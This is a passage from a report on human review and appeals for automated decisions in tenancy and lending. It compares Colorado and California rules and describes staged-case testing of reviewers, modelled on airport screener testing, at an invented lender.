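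Enforcement is likely to be limited at first. For the 2026–27 budget year the legislature gave the department $46,190 for the Act, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time post. The department has said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations adapt. A single late notice to a tenant in Pueblo is unlikely to qualify, so in practice Tafoya depends on the landlord's own procedure. From January 2028 the attorney general must report each year on the cases he brings and the chances he gives companies to correct violations, which should show whether enforcement has grown.

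### California's appeal option

California's rules on automated decisions also take effect on 1 January 2027, but their threshold is very different, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC*. They apply only to businesses covered by the state's consumer privacy law, and only where technology replaces or substantially replaces a human decision, meaning that the business uses the technology's output without human involvement.

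Under California's definition of human involvement, a person must know how to interpret the system's output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If a business meets this definition before it decides a case, the rules on automated decisions do not apply to that case.

In California, Tafoya's rights would therefore depend on what Beck did. If he pressed "refuse" after a glance at the score, the rules could apply. If he read her references, understood the score and refused her because of the eviction, they would not, even though the eviction was someone else's. In Colorado, she could ask for a review in either case.

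Where the California rules do apply, a business must generally let people opt out of the automated decision. It doesn't have to if it offers an appeal to a human reviewer who considers what the person sends in and has the authority to overturn the result. The appeal would be more useful to Tafoya, because she had no reason to opt out before she knew that the software had confused her with someone else. An opt-out would suit an applicant who already knows that screening companies mix up her records.

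California gives businesses a stronger reason to involve a person before the decision, because real involvement ends their duties under these rules. Colorado lets more people appeal afterwards, but organisations can refuse a review that costs too much. A company that works in both states could have Beck read every file carefully and also let anyone he turns down appeal to Kim. This would cost more than meeting either law's requirements, but it would avoid an argument over how carefully Beck had read each file.

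### Cost and the number of appeals

Crenshaw complained that Colorado's department had published no figures on what the rules would cost. Even without those figures, Crenshaw can see roughly where the money goes in a case like this one.

Suppose the landlord refuses 300 applicants a year and 60 ask for a review. At 45 minutes each, the reviews take 45 hours, or $1,800 if Kim's time costs $40 an hour. Holding a $1,450 flat for eight days costs up to about $370 in lost rent, so 60 holds could cost about $22,400, far more than the human review that businesses worry about. A landlord that can't afford to hold flats could still offer the review and promise the next similar flat.

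The complaint about the timetable is fairer. Organisations got the adopted rules about six weeks before the Act was due to apply, and Crenshaw asked for at least twelve months after publication, or for staged deadlines. Larger companies may need that long to change supplier contracts and train reviewers. But every month of delay leaves people like Tafoya without a review, so staged deadlines seem better than postponing everything. Explanations could come first, since an organisation already knows whom it refused and what score it used.

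If all 300 rejected applicants appealed, the reviews would take 225 hours, about six weeks of one person's time. This landlord can manage that, but an employer that rejects 9,000 people might not be able to review every case. Medicare Advantage patients appealed only about one denial in nine, but a clear notice with a named contact could raise that share, and chatbots have made appeals easier to write. Kim can limit the work by asking applicants what is wrong or missing, rather than inviting a long letter, and by grouping appeals about the same problem. If 40 people dispute the same kind of court record, checking how the software matches names will help them more than 40 separate reviews would.

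Some applicants will lie. A tenant could deny a real eviction or send forged receipts. Kim's check of the court file would expose the denial, and a call to the current landlord would probably expose the forgery. Others might appeal only to reserve a flat while they look elsewhere, which is one reason to limit the hold to a few days and to people who raise a specific point. These checks are better than asking every applicant for certified documents, which would mostly exclude honest people who are short of time or money.

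### A review that repeats the first decision

The harder objection is that Kim may agree with Beck. Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) reports a dispute over whether to judge a review by its independence and quality or by whether the reviewer changes the outcome.

The number of decisions Kim changes is a poor test of her reviews on its own, because a high rate of agreement can mean either good first decisions or careless reviews. A target for reversals would also push her to approve people who can't pay. Her notes are better evidence if they show what she opened that Beck did not, and how she assessed the applicant's points. Thornhill's comment to the department proposed records of this kind. The landlord can also test Kim with staged cases to which it already knows the right answer.

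A different reviewer can repeat the original mistake if she sees the same evidence. If Kim had read only Larkfield's summary, she could have refused Tafoya because of another woman's eviction, even if she was completely independent of Beck. The reviewer should read the applicant's reply and the original records, and note a provisional view, before she looks at the score and Beck's reasons.

For a small landlord whose two employees share a desk, even this may not make the reviewer independent. An outside reviewer could take the disputed cases for a fixed fee that doesn't depend on whether the refusal is upheld. The landlord would have to agree in advance to accept the result, because a reviewer who can only recommend a change lacks the authority the Act requires.

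## Testing staff and appeal routes with staged cases

An organisation can test whether reviewers catch the software's mistakes by including some in the cases they review. The ICO calls this mystery shopping, after the retail practice of paying people to pose as customers. Its draft *Guidance on the AI auditing framework* (2020) suggests periodically giving reviewers "deliberately misleading data" that should make them disagree with the software.

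The file must also contain the record that exposes the mistake, such as the payslip that the software misread. Otherwise the test measures nothing.

The ICO's current guidance, *Human review*, describes mystery shopping exercises in which misleading information "is provided if the human disagrees with the AI". This wording is muddled because, taken literally, the test would begin only after a reviewer had disagreed, so it would never test reviewers who agree too easily. The ICO lists mystery shopping as an option to consider, but it expects a written test plan with a sample size, a target accuracy rate and an acceptable tolerance.

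The law firm Shoosmiths suggests that British data protection law requires organisations to train reviewers and assess the quality of their work. It also cites an Austrian case where the court treated training in independent assessment and routine scrutiny of results as signs that decisions were not solely automated. Test records could therefore help an organisation defend its procedure as well as improve it.

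### False bombs and covert passengers

Many airports already test their X-ray screeners with staged cases. A system called threat image projection adds an image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener spots it. Real bombs are so rare that screeners would otherwise get almost no feedback, and people miss more targets when targets are rare. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who fall below a minimum score to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

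Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, report that screeners at one European airport caught 88 per cent of the false threats that software inserted into X-ray images. The researchers then asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the images. The screeners considered 34 per cent unrealistic, either because the software had placed the object badly or because no terrorist would hide it there. One unrealistic image showed a gun lying on top of a small purse. The screeners judged 65 per cent of images with loose items in a tray unrealistic, but only 8 per cent of those with a bag or suitcase.

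Screeners probably find an unrealistic threat more easily than a real one, so Riz à Porta and colleagues think the scores overstate how many real threats screeners would catch. They consider the scores more reliable for comparing screeners, because those who do well on false threats also do better on a certification test.

In the United States, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) runs airport screening. *Aviation Security* (2016), an audit for Congress by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that some airports had not sent in their threat image results, partly because of incompatible software, and that TSA had not analysed the results nationally. GAO later recorded that TSA had issued new instructions for collecting them.

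TSA also sends people through checkpoints with hidden weapons. In 2015 it found that earlier results from one such covert testing programme were unreliable and that the pass rates were probably too high. It hired a contractor to run independent checks. According to Defense Daily, a trade publication, GAO later found that TSA's Inspections office produced good-quality test results, but that Security Operations, which tested the screeners, could not ensure the quality of its own. TSA was moving Security Operations' tests to Inspections.

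Even accurate test results do little good if nobody acts on them. In 2016, TSA did not track whether airports carried out the national recommendations that followed its covert tests. In a later review, GAO again warned that TSA could not be sure it was making efficient progress in addressing security weaknesses.

Another TSA programme is closer to what a lender needs for testing its telephone staff. Evaluators visit checkpoints unannounced and record whether officers give full instructions and treat passengers calmly and respectfully. An appeal route needs this kind of test too, because an employee can follow the right procedure and still leave the person she is dealing with confused.

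### A lender with four reviewers

Suppose Oakhurst Loans, an invented British lender, gets 100 applications a day. Its software scores each from 0 to 100 and recommends approval at 60 or above. Four reviewers make the decisions, and six other employees answer the phones.

Joan Pryce runs four exercises to test staff and appeal routes. She does not manage any of the people she tests, so she has no reason to make their results look good. No regulator has set pass marks for exercises like these, so Oakhurst sets its own. It writes them down before anyone takes part, because it would be easy to lower them afterwards.

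### Explaining a refusal aloud

The exercise uses an invented applicant, Owen Tully, whom Oakhurst has refused a £6,000 loan. Tully earns £1,800 every four weeks, which is £1,950 a month, but the software treated the £1,800 as his monthly pay, and he scored 57.

An employee has five minutes to read the file before one of Pryce's colleagues phones, playing Tully. The caller asks why Oakhurst refused him, how anyone knows the refusal was right, whether a person made the decision and what he can do now. He also asks, "If I pay off my credit card, will I get the loan?", which tempts the employee to promise something. He then asks why his card balance counted for more than his rent. The answer isn't in the file, so the employee should say she doesn't know but can pass the question on.

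Two people listen to the recording and score it separately.

| | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | "You didn't meet our criteria" | Gives the main factors | Also reads out the recorded figures and asks if they are right |
| Uncertainty | Says the score is reliable | Says it can be wrong | Also says how often, or admits that Oakhurst doesn't know, and suggests what may have gone wrong here |
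| Authority | "The system decided" | Says who decided | Also says what that person looked at and who can change the result |
| Appeal | "You can complain if you like" | Explains where to appeal | Also says what to send, the deadline and when he will get an answer |

To pass, an employee must score at least 6 out of 8, with no zeros. She fails regardless of her total if she invents a reason or promises the loan.

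A good answer might begin:

"The software scored you 57 and we need 60. Your income counted against you most. We have it as £1,800 a month. Is that right?"

When the caller says he gets that every four weeks, she could continue:

"Then our figure is too low, though I can't tell you yet whether the correct figure would change the result. We rechecked 200 refusals last year and four were wrong. Farah Nasser made this decision from your score and payslips. Tom Birch can change it. If you email your last three payslips to the address in your letter by 30 June, he'll write to you within ten working days."

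The ICO's *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?* recommends telling people about uncertainty and suggests that a confidence interval could help a rejected loan applicant challenge the decision. Most callers will find "four out of 200" easier to use than a confidence interval.

An employee could learn to recite all eight points without the caller understanding any of them. Pryce therefore plays the recording to someone who has not seen the file and asks her to write down what Tully should do next. If she can't, the employee repeats the exercise.

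Pryce doesn't prompt anyone during the call. She ends it if the employee opens a real customer's file or becomes upset. Afterwards, she and the employee listen to the recording. If most employees score zero on the same item, the cause is probably the information on their screens, and Oakhurst should correct that information before it arranges more training.

### Hiding wrong recommendations among correct ones

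Over four weeks, each reviewer gets 50 staged files among about 450 real ones. The software's recommendation is wrong in ten of the staged files and correct in the other 40. Across the team of four, that makes 40 wrong recommendations and 160 correct ones. At nine minutes each, the staged files take the team 30 hours in total.

Pryce needs staged files with correct recommendations because she knows the right answers in advance and can tell when a reviewer is wrong to override the software. In a real case, nobody can be sure at once whether an override was right.

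Half of the wrong recommendations are refusals and half are approvals. In one refusal, the software has counted a debt that belongs to someone with a different date of birth. In one approval, it has missed a loan repayment that appears in the applicant's bank statements. Before Pryce uses a file, two experienced lenders from outside the team decide it without seeing the recommendation. If they disagree, she drops the file.

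To pass, the team must override at least 32 of the 40 wrong recommendations and no more than 16 of the 160 correct ones. Pryce also records how long each reviewer spent, which documents they opened and what reason they gave. She stops the exercise if real applicants start waiting longer than usual.

The reviewers override 28 of the 40 wrong recommendations (70 per cent), four short of the pass mark. They override 16 of the correct ones (10 per cent), which is just acceptable.

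With so few cases, luck can make a large difference. The reviewers' true rate for errors like these could plausibly be anywhere from about 55 to 82 per cent, which is the 95 per cent interval around the 70 per cent. For the 10 per cent, the interval is about 6 to 16 per cent. Both intervals use the Wilson method, a standard formula for proportions. The real uncertainty is somewhat greater, because the formula treats the decisions as independent but each reviewer made 50 of them.

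Pryce should also count the two kinds of error separately. Suppose the reviewers caught 19 of the 20 wrong approvals but only 9 of the 20 wrong refusals. They would be protecting Oakhurst's money much better than they protect applicants. Perhaps managers ask about every bad loan but never about a good customer turned away, in which case giving reviewers more practice at reading payslips would not fix the imbalance.

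She should not rank the reviewers on these results. If one caught eight of ten errors and another caught six, the intervals for their catch rates are roughly 49 to 94 per cent and 31 to 83 per cent. These overlap so much that the difference may be luck.

### Why both override rates matter

A reviewer who overrode every recommendation would catch all 40 staged errors but get the other 160 files wrong. Oakhurst's reviewers override far fewer, but overriding even 10 per cent of correct recommendations can do a lot of damage when the software is usually right.

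If 20 of every 1,000 real recommendations are wrong, reviewers performing at the rates in the exercise would correct 14 of them and miss 6. They would also override 98 of the 980 correct recommendations. Oakhurst would then make 104 wrong decisions per 1,000, compared with 20 if it followed the software every time. At these rates, review reduces mistakes only if more than one recommendation in eight is wrong.

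Oakhurst still needs reviewers to consider facts the software never had, but telling them to be more sceptical could make the results worse. It could instead require them to identify the record that justifies an override, then repeat the exercise to see whether the 10 per cent falls and the 70 does not.

Baggage researchers have a way to combine the two rates. They use signal detection theory, which divides decisions into four outcomes, as *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* explains. For Oakhurst, these are a wrong recommendation that the reviewer overrides or accepts, and a correct one that she overrides or accepts. A measure called d′ ("d prime") describes how well she tells wrong recommendations from correct ones:

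d′ = z(0.70) − z(0.10) = 0.52 − (−1.28) ≈ 1.8

The function z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. Fifty per cent becomes 0, 70 per cent becomes 0.52 and 10 per cent becomes −1.28. A reviewer who overrides wrong and correct recommendations equally often has a d′ of zero, even if she seems independent.

| Reviewers | Wrong recommendations overridden | Correct ones overridden | d′ | Wrong decisions per 1,000, if 20 recommendations are wrong |
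|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oakhurst's team | 70% | 10% | 1.8 | 104 |
| A team readier to override | 90% | 30% | 1.8 | 296 |
| A team that overrides at random | 70% | 70% | 0 | 692 |

Oakhurst's team and the readier team are equally good at telling the files apart, but the readier team overrides on weaker evidence. Reporting only d′ would hide this difference, and reporting only the errors caught would make the readier team look better. Oakhurst should report both rates and use d′ to see whether training has improved reviewers' judgement or only made them override more often.

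### How many staged errors are enough

Suppose Oakhurst wants to tell customers that its reviewers catch at least 90 per cent of errors like the staged ones. Catching all ten staged errors would not be enough to support this, because reviewers who catch only 80 per cent of such errors would still get a perfect score about one time in ten.

If reviewers catch exactly 90 per cent of errors, the chance that they catch 28 in a row is 0.9 to the power of 28, or 5.2 per cent. For 29 in a row, it is 4.7 per cent. Oakhurst therefore needs 29 staged errors, all caught, to support the claim with 95 per cent confidence. To allow one miss, it needs 46.

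It has to choose between these tests in advance. If it planned for 29 cases, missed one and then extended the exercise to 46, it would get a second chance to pass, and the 95 per cent confidence level would no longer hold.

Good reviewers can also fail the test. A team that really catches 95 per cent of errors has only a 23 per cent chance of catching 29 in a row. If the reviewers miss one, Oakhurst can't yet make its claim, but the miss doesn't show that their catch rate is below 90 per cent, and it would be a poor reason to discipline anybody.

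### An actor appeals

In the third exercise, an actor plays Dawn Pell, whom Oakhurst refused a £3,000 loan because the software left out her wages from a second job. She knows only what is in the refusal notice, and she follows the same route from notice to remedy as Renee Tafoya in Colorado.

Pell rings during a half-hour lunch break. She never uses the word "appeal" and says only, "I think you've got my wages wrong." She sends a slightly crooked photograph of her payslip, because many real applicants don't have a scanner. If Oakhurst misses its own deadline, she rings once more and then gives up, as many customers would.

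Another actor appeals without good grounds. His figures are correct, he has nothing to add and he can't afford the loan. The test includes him because a lender that granted every appeal would otherwise pass.

Oakhurst passes if both actors can open a review with one call or email and get a written answer to each of their points within ten working days. Pell's appeal must succeed and the other actor's must fail. Pell must then be able to accept the loan on the terms she first applied for. An email reversing the decision is not enough if the website still shows "declined" when she logs in.

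After every contact, the actors write down what happened, including how often they had to repeat themselves. Pryce compares their notes with Oakhurst's log. If Pell spent 25 minutes on hold and spoke to three people, but the log shows "customer query resolved", Oakhurst's figures on appeals are unreliable for real customers too.

Pryce has to prepare for a careful reviewer. Tom Birch may ring the employer listed on Pell's payslip, so the phone number on it reaches a colleague who can confirm the job. Pryce steps in if anyone is about to report an actor to the police or a fraud database. She also blocks any payment just before the money goes out.

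### Finding who can stop the software

The last exercise tests what happens when several appeals have the same cause. Pryce invents a fault in which a credit agency's data feed stopped updating on 3 March, so the software still counts debts repaid since then. Over two weeks, she sends in six appeals from applicants with this problem and spreads them among the reviewers. She adds two appeals about debts that are still unpaid, so that the team can't pass by blaming the feed for everything.

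A reviewer can settle each of the six appeals by checking the proof of repayment and approving the loan, but as with Robodebt, that alone would not fix the fault.

Once someone reports a pattern, the team has to find a person who can stop the software. Pryce has arranged for the head of lending to be "on a flight" that day, so whoever takes over must log in to a copy of the system and switch it off. Saying "I'd ring IT" doesn't count, because IT may want a signature from the head of lending.

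| What Pryce times or checks | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Someone links the appeals | Within one working day of the third |
| The team reaches a person who can stop the software | Within two hours of the link |
| That person stops the test copy | Within 30 minutes of hearing the evidence |
| The team lists who else may be affected | Everyone refused since 3 March with a debt repaid after that date |
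| Work continues without the software | A written plan by the end of the day |

For the last item, the ICO suggests agreeing in advance on a fall-back and how long it will operate while developers repair the system. Oakhurst's plan should calculate how long its staff could manage without the software. A file would take 20 minutes instead of nine, so four reviewers, each working seven and a half hours, could decide 90 of the 100 files that arrive each day. After five days, 50 applicants would be waiting. Oakhurst could manage that with some overtime, but it could not manage several months without the software.

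Pryce plays the credit agency's helpdesk and tells the team only what a real helpdesk would know. If somebody is about to switch off the real system or write to real customers, she says an agreed word and everyone stops.

### Protecting applicants and staff

The staged files should describe invented people. Changing the name on a real customer's file is not enough, because her employer, debts and postcode could still identify her. Oakhurst also has to check that no invented detail, particularly a phone number or bank account, belongs to someone real.

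Reviewers see staged and real files in the same queue, but Oakhurst stores the staged ones in a separate database. A hidden code prevents the staged files from triggering a payment, a letter or a credit search, and keeps them out of the data that Oakhurst uses to train its software or report its results. Before the exercise, Pryce runs one staged approval and one staged refusal through the system and checks that it sends nothing outside Oakhurst.

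She should tell staff about the tests but not when each one will happen:

"From 1 June, some of the files and calls you deal with will be tests involving invented people. We'll tell you afterwards which they were and show you the right answers. The results won't affect your pay or appraisal. If you override the software because of something in the file, we won't penalise you, even if we would have decided differently."

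Keeping the last promise also corrects errors in the test. Suppose three of the 16 reviewers' overrides of "correct" recommendations cite a payment that both outside lenders missed. Pryce should change the answer key, count those overrides as right and thank the reviewers. If she marked them wrong, people would learn to guess what she wanted.

Ten staged errors are too few to judge one person, so Pryce should give a reviewer with a poor result more staged cases before taking them off applications. A reviewer who then misses nearly all the errors should stop deciding applications until they have retrained, and Oakhurst should recheck their recent real decisions. Some of Oakhurst's customers might want the stricter rule used in American airports, where officers who fail a covert test must leave the duty tested until they have retrained, because a reviewer who accepts everything can do real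 harm. The ICO's 2020 draft recommends both retraining reviewers and checking whether they have too many cases to decide in the time available.

Airport screeners learn at once whether they caught a fake threat, which helps them improve. But if Pryce debriefed her reviewers this way, they would soon know what her staged files looked like. She could withhold feedback during the four weeks when she measures the team, then train them on a different set of files, giving the answer after each one.

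She needs rules for ending an exercise early. She stops if a staged file affects a real record, a real applicant misses a deadline or a member of staff is distressed. She also stops if the exercise uncovers a real fault, because Oakhurst should deal with that before finishing the test.

### What staged cases can miss

Reviewers may recognise the staged cases. In lending, they might notice an address that doesn't exist, a payslip with no creases or an applicant whose only problem is the one being tested. A reviewer who spots these signs will do well on the test without being any better at reviewing real files. After the exercise, Pryce can show reviewers a mixture of staged and real files and ask which were staged. If they do no better than guessing, the staged files were probably realistic enough. If they are right 80 per cent of the time, she should treat the 70 per cent catch rate as an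 overestimate.

The tests also increase the number of errors reviewers see. If 2 per cent of real recommendations are wrong, each reviewer would normally see about nine errors in 450 files. Pryce's ten staged errors more than double that. Airports add false threats partly because people search better when they find something more often. Oakhurst's reviewers may therefore miss more real errors once the staged files stop.

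Staged cases also test only for faults that somebody has imagined. If the software confuses two benefits that only one applicant in 1,000 receives, Pryce will not include that fault in her files unless she already suspects it. Checking real files at random is unlikely to help much, since a sample of 200 would contain no such applicant about four times in five. The applicant is more likely than Oakhurst to notice the fault, provided the refusal shows which income was counted.

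It is harder to know whether the exercises improve real decisions. Riz à Porta and colleagues cite research suggesting that feedback improves motivation and attention, which gives some reason to expect that they do. But their own study measured how realistic the images looked, not whether screeners who had seen them caught more real weapons. Loan reviewers also do different work, because they read documents for minutes rather than search an image for seconds.

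A large lender could test this directly by randomly choosing half its reviewers to start the exercises in spring and the rest in autumn, then having independent staff recheck real decisions from the summer. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 70 to 85 per cent in the share of errors caught, it would need about 120 real errors in each group. If 2 per cent of recommendations are wrong, that means rechecking about 6,000 files per group. At 20 minutes a file, the rechecking would take 4,000 hours, more than two years of one person's work. Oakhurst can't afford that on its own, but a regulator or a group of lenders could share the cost.
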